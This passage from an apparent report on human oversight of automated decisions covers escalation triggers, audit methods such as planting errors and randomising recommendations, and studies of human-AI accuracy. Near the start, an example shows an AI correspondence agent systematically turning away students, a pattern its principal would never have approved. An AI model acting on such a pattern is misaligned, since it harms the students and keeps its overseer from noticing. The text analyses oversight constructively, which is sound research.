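*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) accepts that nobody can foresee everything. It proposes that whoever deploys an agent write a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and what it should take into account. The agenda also contains *escalation triggers*, conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to a person. These could include high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or the agent's own uncertainty. The limits set in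 advance therefore also specify when someone should step in during the decision.

The person also revises the agenda after seeing what the agent did. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It declines many meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Over a week, it turns away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would never have agreed to this pattern, but nobody could have spotted it by approving the refusals one at a time. Once the head sees it, they can change the agenda to give students priority.

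This is a good answer to the claim that advance limits are rigid, but only a partial answer to the original objection, because a trigger works only if the system detects that something is unusual. A benefits program with no field for illness would treat a missed deadline after a stroke like any other, perhaps with high confidence, and would not escalate it. The audit would help later claimants, but it would come too late for this one, as it would for the students the agent turned away in the first week.

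Baum and colleagues argue that the person who set the limits must still answer for such harm, even if they were careful and couldn't have foreseen it. They must explain and justify the agenda, but they don't necessarily have to accept blame. Baum and colleagues also say that a high-risk deployment should wait if the agent can't reliably follow an agenda or if people can't inspect and revise how the agent works.

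They admit that their approach could also create an illusion of control. An organisation could write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the reports without changing anything the agent does. An auditor who confirmed only that the documents existed would be checking the manager's presence instead of the caseworker's.

### The people a decision is about

The claimant in hospital has information that the program, the caseworker and the manager lack. An appeal can bring that information into the process even when no automatic trigger fires. Baum and colleagues note that people affected by an agent need recognised standing and enough resources to challenge it.

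Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight focuses too much on the operator. A caseworker may exercise sound judgment while the claimant has no room to understand, question or reshape the decision. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for choices that change a person's life and are hard to reverse. People have an illusion of opting when a system seems to offer them a meaningful choice but weakens their ability to work out what they want and to contest the alternatives.

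Ji considers appeals and similar remedies valuable but limited, because they usually begin after someone else has set the goal. A refused claimant might learn that attending two more training sessions would restore the payment, which is useful but gives them no say in whether the sessions are a sensible condition. Ji's argument is philosophical and mainly concerns choices such as a career, so it applies less directly to a routine benefits claim than to a refusal that pushes someone to move house or give up a course.

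A manager might try to represent claimants by imagining what they would want. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, tested how well people do this. They asked 2,449 people in the United States and Britain whether a public servant or an AI program should decide welfare claims, if the program was faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections for each week saved, and Britons would accept 5 points more.

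Welfare claimants in the United States and Britain were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about six points on a 100-point scale in each country. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Those who had claimed other benefits or knew a claimant didn't guess noticeably better. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers without significant bias. Telling British participants that claimants could appeal to a human didn't change their preferences about AI. The gaps are modest, but they suggest that a manager should ask claimants instead of guessing.

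Amsterdam developed an algorithm called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, it used 15 data points and an employee checked its results. The city's project history on openresearch.amsterdam records that the developers presented it in late 2021 to the Participatieraad, an advisory council of citizens and interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, because it considered the use of variables such as age discriminatory and the use of personal data disproportionate.

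The city removed some variables and ran a pilot in 2023 anyway. It found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but it couldn't establish whether the system discriminated. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports says the pilot was still biased and no more effective than caseworkers. In November 2023 the responsible alderman ended the project because the city couldn't be sure of preventing discrimination, and the city council later agreed.

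The Participatieraad clearly influenced which variables the algorithm used. Its influence on the decision to stop is harder to establish. Its advice alone had not prevented the pilot. The alderman's reason for stopping matched one of the Participatieraad's objections, but an outside expert had also just recommended ending the project because of the risk of unequal treatment, and the pilot had failed to rule that risk out.

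## How could an auditor test whether the human took part?

The Participatieraad's influence is hard to establish partly because Amsterdam ended Smart Check only once and had several reasons for doing so. By contrast, a caseworker decides hundreds of similar claims, so an auditor can change what the caseworker sees and check whether the decisions change. Such tests take time and can affect real claimants, so it makes sense to check first whether the caseworker can influence the decisions at all.

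### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- *Causal power*: the person can change the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out.
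- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. They treat fitting intentions as a separate condition because a responsible person can still do harm on purpose. One of their examples is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

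| Condition | How it could fail in the benefits office | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The caseworker holds back a refusal, but the letter goes out anyway | Hold back a dummy refusal and follow it to the end of the process |
| Epistemic access | The screen shows the program's summary but not the claimant's letters | Tell the caseworker that a file contains a mistake and see whether they can find it |
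| Self-control | The caseworker is exhausted by the afternoon | Compare the workload with the time that careful reading takes, and check how accuracy changes over a shift |
| Fitting intentions | The caseworker gets a bonus for clearing the queue | Read the performance targets and ask staff privately what happens to people who object |

Checking whether the human has causal power takes little effort and can settle the question. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a broken stop button. If the letter goes out whatever the caseworker clicks, the auditor needs no further tests, because nothing the caseworker thinks will affect the claimant.

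A reviewer's intentions are the hardest to check, because an auditor can observe incentives but not motives. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions can also improve or weaken their review. A reviewer who has to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but one who has to file a report after every override may accept a bad recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

A caseworker can pass all four checks without taking part in the decision. They might have a working button, complete files, a light workload and no bonus, but still click "approve" without reading the files. Strictly speaking, this caseworker lacks epistemic access, because they don't know that a particular refusal is wrong. Someone who knew, and was able and willing to stop the refusal, would almost certainly do so. But inspecting the office can only establish that the caseworker had the means to find out, so the auditor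 still has to check whether they took part.

Gaube and colleagues provide a template for documenting oversight arrangements, with entries for who monitors the system, what information they get, when they should step in and what they can do. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template showed that two people were responsible for oversight and each might leave the work to the other. The template can reveal a badly designed oversight role before anyone tests the person in it, but a completed template describes only what the organisation intends.

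### Record the reviewer's judgment first

The simplest test of the person changes the order of events:

1. The software hides the program's recommendation.
2. The caseworker reads the file and enters "pay" or "refuse".
3. The software shows the recommendation.
4. The caseworker confirms or changes the answer, and the software stores both versions.

Suppose a caseworker does this for 100 claims, and the first answer matches the recommendation on 80 of them. Someone then determines the right answers for the other 20.

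| Who was right at first? | Claims | The caseworker keeps the first answer | The caseworker switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| The caseworker | 5 | 4 | 1 |

This caseworker usually drops objections when the program is right and keeps them when it is wrong. An ordinary approval log would record only the seven overrides, not the 13 other objections the caseworker considered and dropped.

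The 80 matches are much less informative. The program recommends paying 80% of claims, so a caseworker who typed "pay" every time without opening a file would match it just as often. An auditor has to check whether the first answers vary with what is in the files. Even then, the caseworker and the program may both be wrong about some of the claims they agree on.

This test also changes what it measures. A caseworker who normally rubber-stamps recommendations has to produce an answer and may read the file to do so, so good results don't show how they work when the recommendation is already on the screen. An office could avoid this problem by adopting the new order permanently. One reason to do so, according to Sterz and colleagues, is that a score seen at the start acts as an anchor and makes people selectively notice information that fits it. They report that making people think first seems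 to partly counter this. Thinking first didn't protect the doctors in the heart-sound experiment, so the office would need to check whether the change helped.

The first answer also creates a legal complication because it is a written record of an official's deliberation. The Supreme Court protected Wallace from having to explain how he reached his decision, but a refused claimant would have a strong argument on appeal if the file showed that the caseworker had first written "pay". Caseworkers who know this may write whatever they expect the program to recommend. The office could keep first answers in a separate audit file and delete them after the analysis. That would encourage honest answers but deprive some claimants of useful evidence.

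### Decide past cases again

An auditor can examine the results afterwards without changing the caseworker's routine. The auditor draws a random sample of last month's recommended refusals, including any that the caseworker held back, and removes the recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the letter from each file. Two people then decide each claim separately, and a third settles their disagreements. If they could see the original decision, this would resemble the primed checks in the Sydney hospital, where the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer.

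The auditor in the previous section found ten wrong refusals in a sample of 50, or 20%. The sample is small, so the true rate is quite uncertain. The *95% confidence interval* runs from about 11% to 33%, meaning that the method used to calculate this range would capture the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples.

This figure describes errors that got past the caseworker. To calculate a catch rate, the auditor also needs to know how many wrong recommendations the caseworker stopped, so the sample has to include recommended refusals that were never sent. If 40 of 200 recommended refusals were wrong and the caseworker stopped 24 of those 40, the catch rate was 60%.

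Re-deciding past cases uses the program's real mistakes and can only help claimants, since the office can reopen any case it got wrong. Under the ICO's audit toolkit, organisations should have a process for overturning decisions, for example after they discover "one rogue human reviewer".

The main drawback is the time this method takes. If a careful reading takes 20 minutes, two people who each read all 200 refusals need about 133 hours in total to find those 40 errors. If the program improved until only one refusal in a hundred was wrong, they would need about 2,700 hours to read the 4,000 files that contain as many errors. The method would never produce a catch rate for Reviewer D, whose program made no errors.

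The second readers can also miss the same things the caseworker missed. If a claimant's hospital stay isn't in the file, they will refuse the claim too, and the auditor will count the original refusal as correct. The office can reduce this problem by contacting some of the claimants, but that makes the test even slower.

### Plant errors and count the catches

Seeded errors give an auditor wrong recommendations without waiting for the program to make them. Airports have used this method for years.

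Hardly any of the baggage X-rays that airport screeners inspect contain a weapon. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become readier to say that nothing is there, which signal detection theory describes as a rise in their threshold. *Threat image projection* counters this by inserting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays during normal work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require it. The method gives screeners practice and feedback, and it measures their performance.

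*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) contains detailed rules for such systems. The version that applied in January 2020 requires that screeners get no hint that a test image is coming. Afterwards, a message tells them whether they caught it. They also get a message if they raised the alarm when there was no test image, which may have been a false alarm. Screeners log in individually, and the system must be able to store each person's results for at least 12 months.

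Screeners usually catch 80% to 90% of the test images. At many European airports, those who fall below a minimum have to take extra training and pass a test before they can screen baggage again.

These catch rates probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from one European airport and, after correcting for how they chose the sample, estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed a bomb at an odd angle or made it appear to pass through another object. In others, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it inside a bag. Catch rates are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who catch more test images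 also do better in a separate certification exam.

A good score on one task doesn't mean that the whole safeguard works. Good Morning America recalled an earlier ABC News report that undercover teams got weapons or explosive materials past American airport checkpoints in 95% of attempts. Those tests covered the entire checkpoint, including passenger searches, so the figure isn't comparable with a screener's score on X-ray images. But an airport that looked only at X-ray scores could badly overestimate its security.

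In a benefits office, for example, someone outside the caseworker's team writes a test claim that deserves payment. A second person should confirm that a careful reader could tell from the file that refusing the claim would be a mistake. Otherwise, the caseworker might miss the error only because the file was inadequate. The software then puts the claim in the queue with a recommendation to refuse. If the caseworker doesn't issue the refusal, they have caught the error.

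Suppose the caseworker catches 24 of 40 planted errors. With *n* planted errors and an observed catch rate *p*, a standard method called the Wilson interval gives the range

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 24 out of 40, the catch rate is 60% and the interval runs from about 45% to 74%. The caseworker clearly catches some errors, but the office can't rule out that they miss more than half. If the caseworker had caught 6 out of 10, the catch rate would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 31% to 83%. An office that wanted to know the rate to within ten percentage points either way would need about 90 planted errors.

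Someone who held back every refusal would have a perfect catch rate, so the auditor also needs the *false-alarm rate*, *f* in the earlier formula. Suppose the auditor confirms that 200 refusals from the same period were correct.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught, out of 40 | Correct refusals held back, out of 200 | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 24 (60%) | 10 (5%) | 55 points |
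| Holds back everything | 40 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | about 20 (50%) | about 100 (50%) | about 0 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the caseworker who reads the files tells wrong refusals from right ones. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates, the difference between them is about 39 to 69 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. If this caseworker handled real errors equally well, they would stop 24 of the office's 40 wrong refusals each month and mistakenly hold back eight of the 160 correct ones. Someone who held back every refusal would stop all 40 wrong ones and all 160 correct ones, and the office would have no use for the program.

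A fifth of the office's refusals are wrong, so the auditor can't assume that every real refusal the caseworker holds back is a false alarm. Someone has to check the ones held back, so planting errors still leaves some real cases to re-decide.

A completely fictional claim can't lead to a wrong refusal for a real person, although it takes time the caseworker could have spent on real claims. Where airport screeners can't see the bags themselves, airports similarly show them a stored image of a whole bag. Elsewhere, the software adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. The office could likewise show the caseworker a real claim that deserves payment, with a false recommendation to refuse it. This is more realistic and saves inventing a file, but someone could lose their benefits if there is a mistake in the procedure.

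An office can remove a test in time only if it can still reverse the decision. In the benefits office, refusals wait in a queue until five o'clock. As soon as the caseworker clicks, the software should reveal the test, restore the correct recommendation and ask for a new decision. If any of those steps fails, the letter should stay in the queue until someone checks it. An office whose decisions take effect immediately should either use only fictional claims or change only what the reviewer sees, so that approval does nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

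Reviewers may learn to spot the tests. Some baggage screeners recognise test images because they look artificial, and a caseworker might learn that claimants with round-number incomes and no earlier letters are never real. The caseworker could then catch every planted error but no real ones. The European rules are meant to prevent this for images of whole bags, which a screener should not see twice within 12 months. The office could base its tests on claims that were wrongly refused, with the personal details changed, and ask a few experienced caseworkers to pick them out from real claims. If the caseworkers do no better than chance, the tests are realistic enough.

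With 200 recommended refusals a month and one test for every 50, it would take ten months to plant 40 errors. More frequent testing gives results sooner but can also make the reviewer more alert than usual. That alertness is one of the aims of testing in airports, but in an audit it means the catch rate was measured on a reviewer who expects tests, and the rate may fall if the office stops testing.

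A record of the errors a caseworker missed could easily become a tool for discipline, and the Dutch data protection regulator has warned that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly. Small samples would also make such discipline unfair. If the office required each caseworker to catch at least seven of ten planted errors, someone who catches 80% in the long run would fail about 12% of the time, and someone who catches only half would pass about 17% of the time.

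It would be fairer to tell staff that tests take place, use individual results mainly for feedback, and report the catch rate for the whole team. But a team average can hide large differences between caseworkers. If five catch every error and five catch none, the team's rate is 50%, and whether an error in a claimant's file is caught depends on which caseworker handles it. Airports do hold individual screeners to a minimum score, which is easier to justify when each screener sees many test images and a missed threat could bring down an aircraft.

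Testing officials with planted errors threatens the protection of deliberation less than recording their first answers does, because it shows how an official handles a test case, not how the official decided a real one. But the test requires many similar decisions. Wallace set the stockyard rates only a few times in his career, so an auditor could not have tested him forty times.

### Vary the recommendation

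The tests described so far generally need someone to know the right answer, but some claims don't have one. The office's rules might excuse a missed deadline if the claimant had a "good reason", and two sensible caseworkers might disagree about whether a family argument counts. If people who re-decide past cases also often disagree with each other, the auditor can't call the original decision an error.

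An auditor can still find out how much the program influences such decisions by setting its recommendation at random, as researchers did with the 50 analysts. The auditor takes 200 old claims of this kind and flips a coin for each to determine whether the program recommends accepting or rejecting the excuse. Several caseworkers then decide the claims.

| Recommendation | Claims | Excuses that caseworkers reject |
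|---|---|---|
| Reject the excuse | 100 | 80 |
| Accept the excuse | 100 | 30 |

As with the analysts, the difference between the two rows measures the program's influence. It is 50 percentage points (95% interval about 37 to 60). If no caseworker deliberately opposed the program, the program determined about half of these decisions.

A caseworker's decisions can be independent of the program without reflecting judgment. For example, a caseworker might reject every excuse on Mondays and accept every excuse on Tuesdays. The auditor can test for judgment by also varying the file, such as by adding a doctor's letter to half of the copies. A caseworker who judges the claims should respond to the letter whatever the program recommends.

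An auditor could also detect the program's influence in cases with no agreed right answer by recording people's first answers and counting how often they switch after seeing its recommendation. But people sometimes change their minds just because they look at a case twice. Randomly varying the recommendation separates that effect from the program's, so it is the stronger test for discretionary decisions.

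This design would be hard to defend on live claims, because a claimant could lose a month's money on a coin toss, even if both outcomes are permissible. Testing on old claims avoids this problem, though caseworkers may take less care when their decisions have no effect. An alternative for live claims is to withhold the recommendation from a random share of them. Nobody sees false advice, and the claimant gets an unaided human decision, as they would if the program broke down.

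Withholding the program's output also shows whether it improves people's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity.

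Researchers have made such comparisons in medicine too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for failed oversight, cites a randomised crossover study in which forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans both with and without AI assistance. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias. That is a share of errors, not of all diagnoses, so it doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better without the AI, which could have misled them in some cases and helped them in many more.

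### What would compliance testing cost?

Langer and colleagues compare cheap checklists with costly experiments as ways to test compliance with oversight rules. In their examples, an auditor using a checklist might check whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an experiment, researchers would watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect problems, step in when necessary and correct bad outputs accurately. The experiments require people who know how to design and interpret studies.

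The estimates below show how much staff time the tests would take at the benefits office. They assume that reading a file takes 20 minutes, inventing a test claim takes an hour, and having someone confirm that the mistake is detectable takes another 20 minutes.

| Test | Work involved | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Record the judgment first | One person reads 100 claims | About 33 hours |
| Decide past cases again | Two people read 200 refusals each | About 133 hours |
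| Plant errors | Staff write and confirm 40 claims, and the caseworker reads them | About 67 hours |
| Vary the recommendation | Caseworkers read 200 old claims | About 67 hours |

These figures leave out the software changes, the analysis and the checks on correct refusals. They are modest for an office that handles 12,000 claims a year, but a small business with one reviewer might find them too high. An office whose caseworker already reads every file would also spend less on the first-judgment test than the table shows, because most of the reading would happen anyway.

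An auditor may need to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff, but Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often. Results also may not transfer from one setting to another. An auditor can learn little from a catch rate for benefit refusals about how well people would oversee a self-driving car. Some goals also lack a measurable standard. A rule may require overseers to prevent unfair decisions, but fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

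They suggest using a checklist first and adding an experiment when the results aren't clear enough. This would save money, but an office with perfect paperwork could clearly pass the checklist, and so avoid the experiment, even if its caseworker reads nothing. A regulator could catch some of these offices by also running the experiment on a small random sample of those that pass. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify it afterwards as the best one possible.

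Gaube and colleagues list the evaluation of oversight among the field's open problems, but their framework helps to decide which test an organisation needs. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails. An office could test this with a drill in which the program goes offline.
- **Error detection.** A person recognises inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Planted errors test this directly.
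- **Synergy.** The person and the system together do better than either would alone. To show this, an office has to compare people with the program, people without it, and the program by itself.

An office that advertises the combined strengths of people and AI needs to prove that the two perform better together than either does alone, but an office that claims only to have someone who can take over in an emergency does not.

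The framework also distinguishes overseers who correct single outputs from those who look for patterns and those who enforce rules. Most of the tests in this section apply to the caseworker. To test the person who reviews monthly statistics, an auditor could plant a pattern in a copy of the figures, such as a sudden rise in refusals for one district, and see whether anyone asks about it.

### Does any regulator require these tests?

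None of the data protection or AI rules described earlier clearly requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. In its checklist for EU institutions, the EDPS recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, and the Dutch regulator suggests the same. The ICO's audit toolkit lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information under "options to consider", separately from the measures the regulator expects.

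British practice may need more than an option. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The accompanying guidance was also still a draft then.

The AI Act could eventually lead to testing, because standards bodies are working on how to assess the human oversight it requires, but the oversight duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until then, contracts will determine whether a human safeguard is real, if anything does. For example, a city that buys a benefits program could require the supplier to show in a trial that trained caseworkers catch an agreed share of planted errors. The city would still have to repeat the test with its own staff and workload.

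Aviation is the clearest exception, although its rules cover people who search X-ray images, not people who review an AI's recommendations. The rules show that a regulator can specify such a test in detail, down to the messages on the screen, but they also need enforcement. In 2016 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some American airports had not submitted their test results for 2009 to 2014, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required them to. TSA officials also said they did not systematically analyse the results for national trends. The TSA issued new procedures that October and, according to the GAO's follow-up, began sending its regional offices monthly reports naming the airports with missing data.

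## Is human influence worth having when it makes decisions worse?

An auditor could run all of these tests, find that a caseworker changes many outcomes, and then discover that most of the changes were mistakes. To find out whether human influence helps, researchers have to compare the decisions people made with the ones the machine would have made alone.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large city in the eastern United States. From October 2016 to March 2020, an algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The 62 judges in the study decided 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, so they were not rubber-stamping the algorithm's recommendations.

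By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. But a lenient judge will see more misconduct simply because more defendants are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% the algorithm ranked as least risky.

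Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Angelova and colleagues used those judges' results to estimate how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved.

In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more people per 1,000 released. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

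The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an override rate would not have identified them. The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release.

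Letting only the better judges override would require identifying them, and the estimates are too imprecise to do that reliably, even with about 600 cases per judge.

Evidence from a randomised trial in Wisconsin is more favourable to human judgment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed about 1,900 bail hearings. The judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in half of them. The recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but following the tool automatically would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

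The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judge, recommending cash bail in 36% of the cases where the judge didn't see its advice, while the judge imposed it in only 25%. Many of the tool's errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Angelova and colleagues removed such differences in strictness by holding the release rate fixed. The Wisconsin trial also involved only one judge, according to Grimon and Mills, whose experiment is described below.

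### Counting the same shadow twice

A person who is less accurate than a machine may still have information the machine lacks, so the two together could be more accurate than either alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease and some without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. Five specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

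The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them, but this didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Having the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had something to contribute.

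Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from one's own reading).

An ideal reader would set both weights to 1 and count only the evidence the AI adds to their own. The radiologists' behaviour fitted weights of about *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.87, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

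Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The AI uses the same shadow and also reports 25%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 25%. A radiologist who treats the report as separate evidence triples the odds again, to 9 to 9, and concludes the chance is 50%. Giving the AI's report less weight reduces this error, but also discounts any evidence the AI detected that the radiologist missed.

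*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a person and an AI less accurate together if their information overlaps enough, because the person has more evidence to double-count.

Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI dates from 2019, so the 78% figure is weak evidence about current systems. Training might also correct the radiologists' mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

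### Hundreds of experiments

Double-counting may be one reason people with AI so often do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, an automated update on generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both use Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary.

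| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI usually helps people, but on average, using only the person or only the AI, whichever was stronger, would have worked even better. The second figure for 2026 comes from 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did nearly all the reviewing for the update, and the human checks on their work were small.

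In the 2024 review, people and AI together performed better than either alone when people were better at the task (effect size +0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one experiment it covers, people classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, human review will reduce accuracy in more tasks as AI improves.

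Doctors' influence may already make some diagnoses worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group.

These experiments may underestimate what people could learn to do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 review and found that only 10 of the 74 gave participants the right answers as feedback. When participants got feedback and explanations from the AI, human-AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone (+0.30, though with wide uncertainty). With explanations but no feedback, the combinations did worse than the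 better of the two (−0.31). No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. Still, a caseworker who never learns which refusals were wrong has little chance of improving.

Results from people doing their actual jobs are also encouraging. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with teams of American social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For some of the 4,681 families, the teams could consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in those families, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They didn't simply pick the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could think about what had recently changed.

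Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the score would have alone. They had to infer this because the law didn't allow them to let the algorithm decide. Based on the 2024 review, we would expect a gain in this case, because the tool was a fairly simple statistical model and the workers had information it lacked.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the person sued usually doesn't respond. Court attorneys have about four minutes to review a case file that averages 55 pages. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Law students who used an AI assistant were more accurate than students without one. The assisted students also did slightly better than the assistant alone on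 six of seven legal requirements, but those differences could be due to chance.

An office can also use people's judgment without showing them the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* tests a method in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. People who received the AI's answer as advice rejected it 80% of the time in the same situation. The tie-break method was still more accurate overall, because people who received advice also kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right, which happened far more often. A regulator who looked only at how often people rejected the AI's wrong answers would therefore have chosen the less accurate method.

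### What else a person might be for

A less accurate process could still be better if a person adds something that accuracy doesn't measure. The bail study gives a rough idea of the harm, at 24 extra cases of misconduct per 1,000 people released. Whether that is too much depends on what defendants and the public gain from the person's involvement.

In an unusual case, a judge might learn something from the defendant that no form asks about. This requires the judge to participate by listening and being willing to change the outcome. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Human discretion led to extra misconduct in the city, but most defendants never got a real hearing.

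Respect for the people affected is harder to classify. Someone who patiently explains a refusal and answers questions may treat a claimant with respect even if they can't change the decision, so a human's presence has some value if the office is honest about that person's role. But if the claimant believes that this person considered their case, and nobody did, the office is deceiving them. Taking a claimant's reasons seriously is also a form of respect, and it requires a reviewer whom those reasons could persuade.

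Human decision-makers can also check concentrated power. Suppose a minister wants to cut off benefits in a district that voted for the opposition. If fifty caseworkers decide the claims, many of them have to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. If a program decides the claims, one person can cut off the benefits by changing a setting. Caseworkers who click without reading offer a little protection, since they might notice a sudden flood of refusals. To offer more, they have to recognise an improper order and be able to refuse it without losing their jobs. They can do this without judging every claim well, so they could be worth keeping even if they slightly reduce accuracy. But the same discretion lets a prejudiced caseworker mistreat claimants when the minister is behaving properly.

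The last reason, having someone answerable for the decision, is the one that presence alone seems best able to serve.

### A name on the letter

The strongest case for checking only that a human was present is that a signature, which takes little effort to require, gives someone a personal stake in the decision. A caseworker whose name is on a refusal has a reason to read the file, even if nobody ever tests them. The claimant also knows whom to question or complain about. In the foreclosure scandal, the homeowner's lawyer could question Jeffrey Stephan under oath because his name was on the affidavit. Without a signatory, the lawyer might never have discovered that nobody was checking the documents.

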